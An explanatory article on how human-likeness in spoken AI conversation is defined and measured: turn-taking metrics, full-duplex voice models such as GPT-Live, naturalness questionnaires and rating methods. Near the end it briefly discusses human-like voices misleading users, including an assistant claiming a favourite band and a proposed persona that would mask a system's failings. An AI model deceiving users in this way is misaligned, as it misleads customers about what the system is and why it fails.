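# Human-likeness in spoken AI conversation: what naturalness means and how it is measured

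## Spoken AI conversation and its parts

In a spoken AI conversation, a person talks to a computer program and the program answers aloud in a synthetic voice. People hold such conversations with ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, and with the programs that now pick up some business telephones. The general name for the machine is a speech-to-speech system: an AI system that takes speech in and gives speech out, whatever happens in between. (Some engineers keep the name for systems in which a single model handles the sound from end to end.)

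Companies advertise these systems as natural or human-sounding, and researchers try to test how true that is. They test for human-likeness, which is how closely a conversation with a machine resembles one between people in a specified respect. Researchers have to specify the respect because conversation has many parts, and a machine with a flawless voice can still keep interrupting people.

### A short call, timed

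Several terms describe who talks when, and the invented call below includes an example of each. In it, a customer phones a bicycle shop and an AI system answers. Times are in seconds from the customer's first word.

| Start | End | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.8 | Caller | Hi, is my bike ready yet? |
| 2.1 | 3.9 | System | Let me look. What name is it under? |
| 4.3 | 8.9 | Caller | It's under… (silence from 5.0 to 6.2) …Okafor, or it might be my sister's name. |
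| 7.6 | 7.9 | System | Mhmm. |
| 9.3 | 13.1 | System | Found it. The brakes are done, and you can pick it up on Thursday aft— |
| 12.7 | 14.0 | Caller | Thursday? You told me today! |

A turn is a stretch of talk by one speaker before the other takes over. The response gap is the time from the end of one speaker's turn to the start of the other's reply. The system's first reply comes 0.3 seconds after the caller stops, and its answer about the bike comes 0.4 seconds after the caller's second turn. When a reply begins before the other speaker has finished, the gap is negative. The caller says "Thursday?" at 12.7 seconds, but the system doesn't stop talking until 13.1 seconds, so the gap is minus 0.4 seconds.

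A pause is a silence within one speaker's turn. The caller pauses for 1.2 seconds while searching for the right name, which is at least three times as long as any response gap in the call, but the caller has not finished the turn.

Overlap is the time when both speakers are talking. It happens twice here, for 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. The overlaps are similar in length, but only the second changes whose turn it is. The system's "mhmm" is a backchannel, a short listener signal that does not take the turn, and the caller keeps talking. The caller's "Thursday?" is an interruption because it starts while the system is speaking and takes the turn. If the caller had said "mhmm" instead, the system should have kept talking.

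The table does not show prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and loudness of speech). A listener can tell from a drawn-out "under…" at a level pitch that more is coming. Someone who says "Thursday?" might be angry, amused or just checking, and a listener could usually tell which from the sound.

### Three designs

OpenAI has put out three generations of voice system, each with a different design, and describes them in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

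The earliest is a chain of separate models, called a cascade. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* dates OpenAI's version, now named Standard voice, to 2023. One model transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third model reads the reply aloud. Each model has to wait for the one before it, so the delays add up. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), written by two OpenAI engineers, points out that cues such as tone and pacing get lost because only text passes along the chain. In the bicycle call, the language model would receive only the words "Thursday? You told me today!" and would have to guess the caller's mood from them.

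A single audio model takes in sound and produces sound without a transcript in between, so it can use the user's tone and reply sooner. OpenAI's example is Advanced Voice Mode, released in the summer of 2024 according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. The model still works turn by turn. A much smaller program, the turn detector, must detect that the user has finished before the large model can start its reply. According to OpenAI, the detector relies on silence, and a brief pause or a background noise could make the model speak at the wrong moment.

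In the bicycle call, a detector that waits for a fixed length of silence could not both reply promptly and let the caller pause to think. To reply within 0.3 seconds, as the system does at 2.1, it must wait 0.3 seconds at most, and it will then interrupt the caller who is trying to remember a name. To sit out that 1.2-second pause, it must wait longer than 1.2 seconds, which delays every reply in the call by at least that much, plus the time the large model needs. A better detector could also use the words or the pitch (an unfinished "It's under" is a strong hint), but everything else would still have to wait for its one guess. Uberti and Malkani likewise say that guessing too soon cuts the user off and guessing too late makes the response feel sluggish.

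A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as people on a telephone can. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, contrasts this with a walkie-talkie, on which people must take turns speaking. OpenAI launched its full-duplex system, GPT-Live, on 8 July 2026 in two sizes, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini. The model processes incoming sound continuously while it produces its own. Many times a second, without waiting for a separate detector, it selects whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a software tool. It can therefore produce the "mhmm" at 7.6 seconds before the caller has finished, and it can stay silent through the caller's pause by continuing to listen. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which mostly covers safety tests, describes the aim as following pauses, interruptions and changes of pace as they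 happen.

GPT-Live also uses separate models for talking and for harder thinking. When a question calls for a web search or long reasoning, the voice model passes it to a text model (GPT-5.5 at the launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. The voice model can fill a short wait but, as Uberti and Malkani concede, it cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response. An evaluator may therefore hear the work of two models in one voice. If the system gives a wrong pickup date after an awkward silence, the text model could have caused the error, and either model could have caused the silence.

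The Batch's article traces OpenAI's full-duplex design to Moshi, a 2024 model from the laboratory Kyutai, and to PersonaPlex, which the chip maker Nvidia built on Moshi and released in January 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, paired a model for live interaction with a background reasoner before OpenAI did. OpenAI brought these designs to a mass audience.

Nearly all of this account of the three designs comes from OpenAI, which sells the newest one, so it warrants caution. OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in head-to-head comparisons. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), its announcement for software developers, OpenAI also cites a finding from Speak, which makes a language tutor, that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. The argument about silence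 would predict fewer interruptions, but the size of the reduction is hard to assess because the announcement gives neither the number of lessons nor the way Speak counted an interruption.

A product built on a full-duplex model may not behave like one. Developers who want explicit turn boundaries can use turn detection with GPT-Live-1, so two telephone services running the same model could handle a caller's pause differently. An evaluator therefore needs to know the settings as well as the model.

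GPT-Live has had one update since. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began adding GPT-Live-1.1 and a mini version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, to ChatGPT on 15 October 2026, with more natural accents across languages and a wider range of short phrases for telling users that it is searching. GPT-Live-1.1 has the same design as its predecessor, and developers got access on 19 November, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). OpenAI plans to retire the older Standard and Advanced voice from ChatGPT on 11 December 2026, but Advanced voice will continue to handle live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can do so, according to McNeal (2026) in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*.

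### What there is to judge

Someone who calls the bicycle shop's system "human-like" could mean any of five things. The first is the words, which are what a transcript would record, and whether they make sense and are phrased as a person would phrase them. Voice is how the speech sounds, including its accent and any metallic quality. Timing covers gaps, pauses, overlaps and how the speaker handles interruptions. Emotional fit is whether the delivery suits the moment. Social manner is whether the speaker is as polite and familiar as someone in that role would be, and talks for about as long.

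Each part can fail while the others work. The system could stress "Okafor" wrongly (voice), take two seconds over every reply (timing), answer the caller's protest about Thursday promptly and correctly but in a delighted tone (emotional fit), or apologise for half a minute and then mention what a busy morning it has had (manner). In the last case, a caller might find the voice and timing perfect but the manner very strange. The parts overlap, since prosody contributes to voice, timing and emotional fit, and a backchannel involves both manner and timing.

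Ordinary users draw these distinctions without any training. OpenAI had planned to withdraw Standard voice in 2025 but relented after users complained. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* quotes one user who was impressed by Advanced Voice Mode's speed and tolerance of interruption but found the experience awful. The user wrote that the delivery was often over-acted, and added, "The harder it tries to sound human, the more I notice it isn't". A single naturalness score would have averaged the praise for timing with the dislike of the acting, hiding both. This is one person's opinion, but it shows that a later design can have better timing and still sound worse to some listeners.

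Product announcements also mix these layers. OpenAI used "natural" in July mainly to describe the give-and-take of conversation and in October to describe accents. 自由時報 lists the October gains as better pronunciation, better speech recognition, and a steadier accent and voice when the system changes language. An evaluator who measured only response gaps might well have found no change in GPT-Live-1.1.

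### Who does the judging

An overhearer judges a recording of a conversation, and a participant judges one they took part in. The caller to the bicycle shop knows that the silence at 5.0 seconds was spent trying to remember something, felt the length of each wait, and knows whether somebody really had promised the bike for today. An overhearer knows none of this, but can replay the clip and listen for odd stresses without worrying about the bike. Hundreds of overhearers can also judge the same fourteen-second call, which only one person took part in.

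Participants also influence the conversations they judge, more so with a full-duplex system, because everything it does depends on what the other side is doing at that moment. Before the launch, OpenAI sent a growing share of real ChatGPT voice sessions to both Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live, but let users hear only Advanced Voice Mode. Uberti and Malkani report that the test exposed overloaded components and delays that varied with the user's location. It could hardly have shown how people converse with GPT-Live, because users were responding to Advanced Voice Mode's replies.

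The remaining option is to evaluate conversations with a program. It can time thousands of calls to the hundredth of a second, but someone has to give it rules for what counts as a turn. OpenAI had to write such rules for ChatGPT, which displays a voice conversation as a series of separate messages. Its server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor, and keeps the newest message provisional until a speaker has held the floor for long enough. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should generally not become a separate message, while a substantive interjection often should.

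Such rules can reverse a result. In the bicycle call, the system replies twice, after 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, for an average gap of 0.35 seconds. If the program also counts the "mhmm" that begins 1.3 seconds before the caller's turn ends, the average falls to minus 0.2 seconds, and the system appears to habitually talk over its callers.

### Why it has become a practical question

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT with features such as Voice and Dictation. This figure overstates the number who have spoken conversations with it, by an unknown amount, because it includes dictation, where ChatGPT may only transcribe what the person says. In November the company added that voice use had nearly doubled since GPT-Live launched and that almost everyone using voice in ChatGPT was now on GPT-Live. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's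 Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no totals and no method for the increase, so outsiders can't convert it into a number of people. OpenAI expects voice use to grow further, and Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) describes GPT-Live as a step toward a future in which people mainly use AI by talking to it.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for the voice layer and bills separately for the background model. Yelp, the business-review company, uses GPT-Live-1 in a service that answers restaurants' phones and takes reservations and food orders. Its chief technology officer, Alex Levy, says in OpenAI's announcement that callers have begun to speak in fuller, more natural sentences. Many of them presumably called to book a table and did not expect to talk to an AI.

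## Deciding what natural and human-like are to mean

Listeners asked to rate naturalness may judge different things. Suppose the bicycle shop plays its calls to a panel and asks, "How natural was that?" One listener marks the system down for stressing "Okafor" wrongly, another gives it full marks because the voice could be a real person's, and a third rates how easily the caller got an answer. Shirali-Shahreza (2023), in *How Should We Define Voice Naturalness*, ran a listening test for synthetic speech that, as is usual, didn't define naturalness for the listeners, and then examined how they had defined it themselves. Their definitions differed and sometimes contradicted one another.

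Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025), in *What is Naturalness?*, note that speech synthesis researchers keep calling naturalness "nebulous", and that some would like to stop using the word. Rating forms still use it, often alongside another term. *SpokenUS* (2026) presents a program that plays the part of a customer so that developers can test dialogue systems with it. Its evaluators rated "how natural and human-like" the voice sounded on a single five-point scale. That scale has no obvious place for a voice that is smooth but plainly synthetic, or for a real person reading stiffly from a card.

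### Four questions to put to a listener

Some people use "natural" to mean that nothing sounds odd. Speech clinicians use the word this way about human speakers. In *Revisiting the Cerebellum's Linguistic Role*, a study of people with ataxic dysarthria (a speech disorder caused by damage to the cerebellum), trained raters scored recordings on a seven-point scale for how well they matched expected norms of rate, rhythm, intonation and stress. A real person can score badly on this scale, and a synthetic voice with good rhythm could score better.

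Other evaluators want to know whether the voice sounds human. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners answered the question "How real does this voice sound?" on a slider from 0 to 100. In an earlier pilot to test the wording, 15 people used that slider, 13 used one running from "sounds AI-generated" to "sounds human", and everyone also chose between those two labels. The average results for each recording agreed closely across the three methods, with correlations above 0.7 (1 would be perfect agreement). So the phrasing seems to matter little once listeners know that the choice is between person and machine.

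Nussbaum, Frühholz and Schweinberger (2025) combine the two meanings in a theory of voice naturalness, which Lavan and colleagues summarise. The theory defines a voice's naturalness as its closeness to a prototypical human voice, which is the most natural voice possible. By this definition, a hoarse or very unusual human voice would count as less natural than a synthetic voice near the prototype. Lavan and colleagues ask whether the scale should stop at the prototype, since a voice might in principle sound more real to listeners than real people do. They therefore distinguish whether a person or a machine produced a voice from how it sounds.

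The difference between natural and human-like matters when evaluating speech with a foreign accent. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) splits naturalness into human-likeness and conformity to what listeners expect in a context. Accent affected listeners' ratings of "naturalness" more than their ratings of human-likeness, which still reflected differences in quality between systems. I expect most evaluators to want the human-likeness ratings, because a strong accent doesn't make a speaker less human.

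People asked about a voice still judge the words. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2026) found that manipulated sentences sounded less human than the originals, whether a person or a machine spoke them, but only to listeners who understood the language. Comparing voices alone therefore requires using the same sentences for each.

The remaining meanings concern the whole conversation. "Was this like a conversation between two people?" covers the caller's behavior as well as the system's. "Was it easy to talk to?" is a question for participants, who could answer yes even if the system does not resemble a person. For example, a caller who hears "Say your surname" and gets a pickup date five seconds later may find the system very easy to talk to.

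### An interface or a conversation partner

The fullest account of the conversational meaning is *Towards human-like spoken dialogue systems* (2008), by Edlund, Gustafson and colleagues, who were working on forerunners of today's speech-to-speech systems at the Swedish university KTH. They observed that people in their field constantly used "natural" but seldom defined it, and they replaced it with "human-like", meaning more like human–human interaction.

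They start from the idea that people make sense of a talking machine by treating it as something they already know. Some treat it as an interface, so that saying "Bath" to a train-booking system is like picking Bath from a list on a web page. Others treat it as a conversation partner, greeting it and expecting it to follow what they say as a person would.

Edlund and colleagues concede that they cannot prove this, but they cite observations that fit it. Other researchers measured how long callers' replies to a machine's greeting lasted and found two clusters, one close to the length of replies between people and the other from a clipped style they named "menu-speak". In a test of a partly simulated system, six of eight users said things like "uh-huh" at every opportunity and two never did. Some callers to a Swedish telephone company, knowing that a machine had answered, said nothing after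 "How may I help you?", apparently waiting for a list of options.

On this view, nobody is permanently one type of user, and a system's design can push people toward either type. Opening with "Hello!" encourages conversation, while "This is the automated travel booking system" encourages keywords. Backchannels also have an effect. In one collection of calls to human operators, some callers talked for minutes while the operator murmured along, but these very long turns disappeared when recorded prompts without backchannels replaced the operator.

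Edlund and colleagues therefore define naturalness as coherence. A system is natural if it behaves as one would expect a person to behave, and less like some other familiar thing such as a web form. If the bicycle shop's system opens with a chatty "Hi, what can I do for you?" and then accepts only "repairs" or "sales" as answers, it is incoherent, and callers will not know how to speak to it. A system that offered the two options from the start would be coherent and perhaps excellent, but not natural in this sense.

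They also suggest a picture between the two, which they call the android. It is a machine that takes turns and repairs misunderstandings as people do but does not show or recognize emotion. The ChatGPT user who admired Advanced Voice Mode's speed but hated its acting might have been happy with such a machine.

### The two-way mimicry target

To turn the definition into a test, Edlund and colleagues compare two conversations. In one, a person talks to another person. In the other, the same sort of person talks to a computer in the same situation. The test, which they call the two-way mimicry target, has two parts:

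- The computer should behave as the human partner did.
- The user should behave towards the computer as they did towards the human partner.

Evaluations of spoken AI systems usually assess only the system. The definition here also covers how the user talks, because a system might produce perfect speech while users still speak to it in menu commands, and such a conversation does not resemble one between people.

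The comparison is about which system is more similar to people, which may not be the faster or better one. Fewer wrong words are always an improvement in speech recognition, but for pauses, overlaps and turn lengths, neither more nor less is always better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bicycle shop's staff reply to four callers after gaps of 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, and that three systems take the same four calls. One simple way to measure similarity is to pair each system's shortest gap with the staff's shortest, its next shortest with their next shortest, and so on, and then average the differences.

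| Who answers | Response gaps (seconds) | Average gap | Average difference from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop staff | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 | n/a |
| System A | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| System B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| System C | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

System A is the fastest and the least human-like. System B matches the staff's average exactly, but it replies after precisely 0.3 seconds every time, which no group of people does. System C is the slowest and the most human-like, because its gaps vary as the staff's do. This is why Edlund and colleagues compare whole distributions rather than averages. They also insist on comparing replies given in the same context, since people take longer to answer "When will it be ready?" than "Hello".

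Their real example comes from the Swedish telephone company TeliaSonera, which was building a system to route customers' calls. Before the software existed, the company's customer-service operators simulated it, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Customers called with real problems, and an operator answered by pressing keys that played recorded prompts. The opening prompt told callers that they were talking to a machine but could speak freely, and later prompts took them through a menu. When a call was going badly, the operator could transfer it to themselves and talk to the customer as a human.

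The researchers used those rescued calls as the human reference. The operators got the information they needed in every one, so the callers' problems had not been hopeless, and the researchers could see what the operators did that the prompts did not allow. They redesigned the prompts to allow it, collected a new batch of calls, and compared how many words callers used to describe their problem. In the first batch, the distribution of lengths was unlike that of the human conversations, but after the redesign it was similar. The redesigned system was therefore more human-like in the length of users' utterances.

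That conclusion is rightly narrow. It covers one feature of one half of the target, and an operator chose the prompts in both batches. The reference calls were also unusual, because each had already failed with the "machine" before a person stepped in. The result does not show that the new version was better. Edlund and colleagues note that designers of commercial systems at the time liked callers to use brief keywords, which their software could handle.

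Yelp's report that callers to its GPT-Live-1 service have begun to speak in fuller sentences is similar evidence about the user's half of the conversation. To test it, Yelp would need to compare the length of those sentences with the length of callers' sentences when restaurant staff answer the phone. Another complication is that users' behaviour depends on what they believe they are talking to, as well as on what the machine does. Edlund and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Amalberti and others in which two groups spoke to a human over a noisy line, but one group believed they were speaking to a computer. The groups behaved differently, mostly near the start, and the difference faded. An evaluator should therefore look past the first few exchanges.

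### Judging the machine from its user

In *Towards Objective Evaluation of Socially-Situated Conversational Robots* (2023), Inoue, Lala and colleagues in Kyoto scored a robot's human-likeness from the behavior of the people talking to it. They had 69 university students talk for eight minutes each, in Japanese, about difficulties during the COVID-19 pandemic. The listener was ERICA, a robot that looks like a woman. It ran by itself in 20 conversations, and in the other 49 a hidden operator spoke through it and controlled its gaze and gestures.

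The researchers cut the recordings into 924 one-minute clips and removed the robot's voice and image, leaving only the student. Five people watched each clip and guessed whether the student was talking to a human or an autonomous system. A clip's human-likeness score is the share of viewers who guessed "human".

The published counts give an average of 0.33 for clips with the autonomous system and 0.53 for those with the operator. The method does detect a difference, but judges said "human" only slightly more than half the time even when a real person was talking. An evaluator who didn't know this might call a system that scored 0.5 mediocre, even though that is close to the operator's score.

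Students in conversations that scored higher tended to talk for longer in total (a correlation of 0.35), use more different words (0.33) and reply sooner after the robot stopped (−0.35). Inoue and colleagues describe these correlations as weak. They also trained a program to predict each conversation's score from 17 such behaviours, with an average error of 0.146. That error is hard to judge without knowing the error from guessing the overall average every time, and it looks large next to the gap of 0.20 between human and machine.

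The students' own opinions are more interesting, because they show how far apart the meanings of "natural" can lie. After each conversation the students filled in a questionnaire, and its items correlated with the human-likeness score as follows:

| Student's statement | Correlation with human-likeness score |
|---|---|
| The robot understood the talk | 0.39 |
| The robot responded with good timing | 0.25 |
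| I was satisfied with the dialogue | 0.21 |
| The robot's reaction was like a human's | 0.19 |
| The robot was easy to talk with | 0.12 |
| The words uttered by the robot were natural | 0.07 |
| I think the robot was being operated by a human | −0.30 |

A system could do well on this score and be no easier to talk to. The last row is also odd, because if the score tracks the presence of a human, students with high-scoring conversations should have been more inclined to suspect an operator, but they were less inclined to. The paper does not explain this. The students and the judges may have been responding to different things, but I wouldn't rely much on the score until someone has explained the result.

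The Kyoto group later tried the approach in other kinds of conversation, this time to predict users' average ratings on a seven-point scale. In *An Analysis of User Behaviors for Objectively Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2024) compared attentive listening with practice job interviews and first meetings between strangers. The user's response gaps carried about 16% of the weight in the prediction for first meetings, but only 6 or 7% for the other two. Disfluencies, where the user breaks off and corrects a word, went with higher ratings in job interviews and lower ratings in first meetings. Applicants may stumble more when the interviewer asks searching questions. Because the same behaviour can go with opposite ratings depending on the system's role, a formula developed for interviews can't be used for first meetings.

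### What users themselves mean by human

The definitions so far come from researchers, but Doyle, Edwards and colleagues (2019) at University College Dublin asked users. In *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction*, 21 people put the same nine questions to Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and a member of the research team. The questions ranged from "How are you today?" to the square root of a three-digit number. Each participant then listed words for how the three differed and gave an opposite for each word, producing pairs such as "spontaneous" and "pre-programmed". This method, called the repertory grid technique, is useful because the researchers do not suggest the answers.

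The participants produced 266 pairs, which the researchers sorted into eight themes (three pairs fitted none of them):

| Theme | Pairs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 72 | Opinion and experience, or only facts |
| Interpersonal connection | 48 | Warmth, humour, seeming genuine or fake |
| Linguistic content | 41 | Formality, length and style of answers |
| Performance and capabilities | 27 | Speed, accuracy, signs of having understood |
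| Conversational interactivity | 24 | Whether an answer leads to more conversation |
| Identity and role | 21 | Human or machine, equal or servant |
| Vocal qualities | 17 | Clarity and expressiveness |
| Behavioural affordances | 13 | Having to adapt one's own speech |

Only 17 of the 266 pairs, about 6%, concerned the voice, so a listening test that plays single sentences would miss nearly everything the participants talked about. The count does not measure importance, though, since one pair about an unpleasant voice could matter more than ten about knowledge. The human partner was also in the room and could gesture, while Siri and Alexa in 2019 mostly answered one question at a time. Participants complained that the exchange stopped after every answer, a complaint that would hardly apply to GPT-Live. A newer scheme by Li and colleagues, made for judging today's systems, has 18 dimensions.

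The Dublin group then looked for a smaller set of dimensions. In *What Do We See in Them?* (Doyle, Clark and Cowan, 2021), 356 people rated the voice assistant they used most on 51 pairs of opposites drawn from the earlier interviews and existing questionnaires. Principal component analysis, which finds items that rise and fall together, left 23 pairs in three groups. Competence and dependability accounted for 24% of the variation in the answers, human-likeness for 16%, and cognitive flexibility (flexible, interpretive, spontaneous) for 9%. Human-likeness correlated only weakly with competence (0.21), so people could think an assistant both capable and machine-like.

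The human-likeness group includes "warm", "empathetic", "personal", "authentic" and "social" as well as "human-like" and "life-like". The pair nearest to turn-taking, "interactive" as opposed to "start-stop", is in the flexibility group. The human-likeness items measure something closer to warmth than to whether the speaker is human, so a brusque but unmistakably human shop assistant would probably score poorly on them.

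This work led to a questionnaire that evaluators can use as it stands. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023) cut the list to 18 pairs, six of them for human-likeness, and tested it on further samples of 117 and 254 people. Answers stayed fairly stable when the same people repeated it after 4 and 12 weeks. Such questionnaires are scarce. A review that Doyle and colleagues cite found 40 studies of speech interfaces that measured attitudes by questionnaire, and in 38 of them the researchers had made up their own.

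### Whether human-likeness is the right goal

An evaluator can measure resemblance to people without thinking it desirable. Whether it is desirable has been in dispute for decades.

The case for making systems human-like starts with the fact that everyone already knows how to talk. Conversation between people is fast, flexible and enjoyable, and speakers repair misunderstandings almost as they happen. Edlund and colleagues argue that a system can benefit from these strengths only if users treat it as a conversation partner. For some products, such as game characters, human-like behaviour is the whole purpose. There is also a little experimental support. Hjalmarsson and Edlund took recorded conversations between people and replaced one speaker with a synthetic voice, either keeping or removing that speaker's hesitations and half-sentences. Listeners found the version that kept them more human-like,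 more polite and more intelligent, and no less efficient. However, these listeners were only overhearing the conversations, and a caller in a hurry might judge the hesitations differently.

One argument for machines that sound like machines is that much of the usefulness of speech doesn't depend on resembling a person. People can use speech while driving, over any telephone, or when they can't use a keyboard. Imitation can also put people off. In the 2019 interviews by Doyle and colleagues, one participant felt "manipulated" when Alexa named a favourite band, and another said that a joke about *The X-Files* made them think of the Silicon Valley employee who must have written it. The most common worry is that imitation raises expectations. Doyle and colleagues cite an argument by Moore and others that a human-like voice leads people to overestimate what a system can do, so the conversation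 breaks down when they rely on abilities it lacks.

Edlund and colleagues answered several objections in advance, with mixed success. They argued that human-likeness is feasible because a system need only act human enough for people to respond to it as they would to a person. Later developments support this argument. Lavan and colleagues found that cloned voices could sound as real as recordings of people, and full-duplex systems have since reached the public. Edlund and colleagues answered the fear that near-human machines would be eerie mainly by noting that nobody had yet reported this reaction among users of such systems.

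They conceded from the start that they saw little reason to think a human-like component would improve every system. A voice-operated ticket form, for example, may be fine as it is.

Their reply about raised expectations is their weakest. They accept that users will expect more understanding from a machine that talks like a person, but argue that this is no reason to stop doing research. That is a fair answer for researchers, but it doesn't help a shop choose a voice for its phone line. They also suggest giving the machine a character that explains its failings, such as someone who is arrogant or on a bad line. This might be charming in a game, but in a repair shop it would deceive customers about why they can't get an answer.

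The gap between how human these systems sound and what they can do has narrowed since 2019, so the worry about expectations is somewhat weaker. The complaint about Alexa's favourite band still applies, because better engineering does not give a machine a taste in music, and a more convincing delivery could make the pretence worse.

Asking people what they want has not settled much. In a survey about robot companions that Edlund and colleagues cite, 71% wanted the robot to communicate in a more human-like way, but only 36% wanted it to behave more like a human and 29% to look more like one. These answers favour something like the android. As a warning, they also describe an experiment in which two groups each tried a different version of a talking robot cat and each said it preferred the version it had tried, which suggests that people are poor judges of a machine they have not used.

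More recent work asks whether speech suits its purpose, a quality called appropriateness. *Is Natural Always Appropriate?* (2026) had listeners judge human and synthetic speech for five uses: reading aloud, acting, spontaneous conversation, a conversational assistant and an animated character. More human-like speech was also more suitable for some of these uses, but not for others. I think appropriateness is the most sensible goal, but it gives evaluators more work because they must specify what the speech is for. It also doesn't replace other measures. A shop that decides a slightly mechanical voice suits it best may still need to know whether callers can interrupt.

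### Matching the measure to the meaning

Each row below pairs one meaning with a question or comparison that fits it. The conversational meaning has two rows because the mimicry target has two parts. The rows on the partner's character and on suitability cover the meanings that the Dublin interviews and the dispute over the goal add to the original four.

| What "natural" is to mean | What to ask | Suitable measure |
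|---|---|---|
| Free of oddity | Does the rate, rhythm, intonation or stress sound wrong? | Trained raters on a seven-point scale, with expected norms spelled out |
| Like a human voice | How real does this voice sound? | The 0-to-100 slider of Lavan and colleagues, with real people speaking the same sentences |
| Like a human partner in character | Is it warm or cold, personal or generic? | The six human-likeness pairs of Doyle and colleagues |
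| Like a conversation between people: the machine's side | Does it behave as a person in this role would? | Distributions of response gaps, overlaps and turn lengths, set against a human reference |
| Like a conversation between people: the user's side | Do users talk to it as they would to a person? | Length of users' utterances, as in the call-routing study, or judges who hear only the user, as with Inoue and colleagues |
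| Easy to talk to | Was it easy to talk with? | Participants' ratings straight after their own call |
| Suited to its role | Does this speech suit a repair shop's telephone? | Listeners' ratings, with the role named in the question |

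## Having people rate or compare conversations

Most methods for asking people to judge a spoken conversation come from telephone engineering. In the most common method, listeners hear a clip and rate it from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings into a mean opinion score. If five listeners rate a clip 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, its score is 3.6.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, issues the standard procedures as numbered recommendations. In ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1993), people rate single clips, rate how much worse a clip sounds than an original, or hold a conversation and rate it. The current version, ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), is known as P.800 and adds a procedure for comparing two clips.

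Some faults matter mainly to people who are trying to converse. A two-second delay may not bother someone listening to a recording, but it makes callers talk over each other. Recommendation P.805 (ITU, 2007) therefore sets out conversation tests for faults such as delay, echo and interruptions. Recommendation P.804 (ITU, 2017) adds separate scores for the listening, speaking and interaction phases of a call. These tests were meant for telephone lines with a person at each end. When an AI system is at one end, the evaluator still has to decide whether people should judge its words, voice, timing, emotional fit or manner.

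### Participants and overhearers

Researchers can ask the participants to rate a conversation or play a recording of it to a panel, and the two groups may well disagree. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, compared the two groups' judgments of 155 conversations in Japanese. Each participant chatted with an animated character controlled by a hidden operator, then answered 18 questions about the conversation. Five outsiders watched the video and answered the same questions.

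| Description of the conversation | Correlation between participants and outsiders |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfying | 0.38 |
| Boring | 0.32 |
| Awkward | 0.27 |
| Uncomfortably paced | 0.23 |
| Slow | 0.17 |
| Cooperative | 0.07 |
| Average of all 18 items | 0.34 |

Outsiders were a little better at recognizing dull conversations than slow ones. A correlation of 0.17 means their answers account for only about 3% of the variation in the participants' answers. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since each participant answered each question only once. Still, the figures for pace suggest that a panel of outsiders may not judge timing reliably.

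The outsiders also drew fewer distinctions. A single dimension, roughly good versus bad, explained 79% of the variation in their answers, compared with 48% in the participants'. Averaging the five outsiders' answers probably removed some of the detail, so the real difference may be smaller.

Panels do better at comparing systems than at rating individual conversations. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) took typed conversations with four chatbots, which the participants had already rated, and had three outsiders read and rate each one. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.32 for individual conversations, but at 0.97 when averaged by system. The 0.97 is based on very few data points, though, and the correlation fell to 0.61, which could be due to chance, when only the order of the systems was compared. Participants had also rated conversations about happy and unhappy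 situations differently, but the outsiders' ratings did not show this difference.

An apparent exception is *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation in which some participants dropped out and people who had not taken part in the conversations rated usability in their place. After adjustment for translation quality and other factors, these raters' scores differed from the participants' by a negligible 0.009. However, two groups can give the same average score and still disagree about which conversations went well.

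Human-likeness may be especially hard for a panel to judge. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) had outsiders rate conversations with programs that recommend products on 18 dimensions, and "humanness" was the least reliable. On a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency), the reliability of humanness ratings was 0.12 for a single annotator and 0.41 for the panel's average. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of a single rating. By that formula, an evaluator would need about 17 annotators per conversation to reach 0.7 for humanness, but about six for satisfaction, where *r* was 0.30.

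These figures vary between studies. For *SpokenUS*, averages over three evaluators reached 0.726. The evaluators had full scoring rubrics, and the seven systems they compared may also have differed more obviously.

Evaluators can sensibly ask participants about waiting, being interrupted and ease of use, and ask overhearers about the voice or about which of several systems is better on average. If the budget allows both, the shop can check how closely the ratings from its panel of overhearers match those from its callers before relying on the panel.

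### Clips and context

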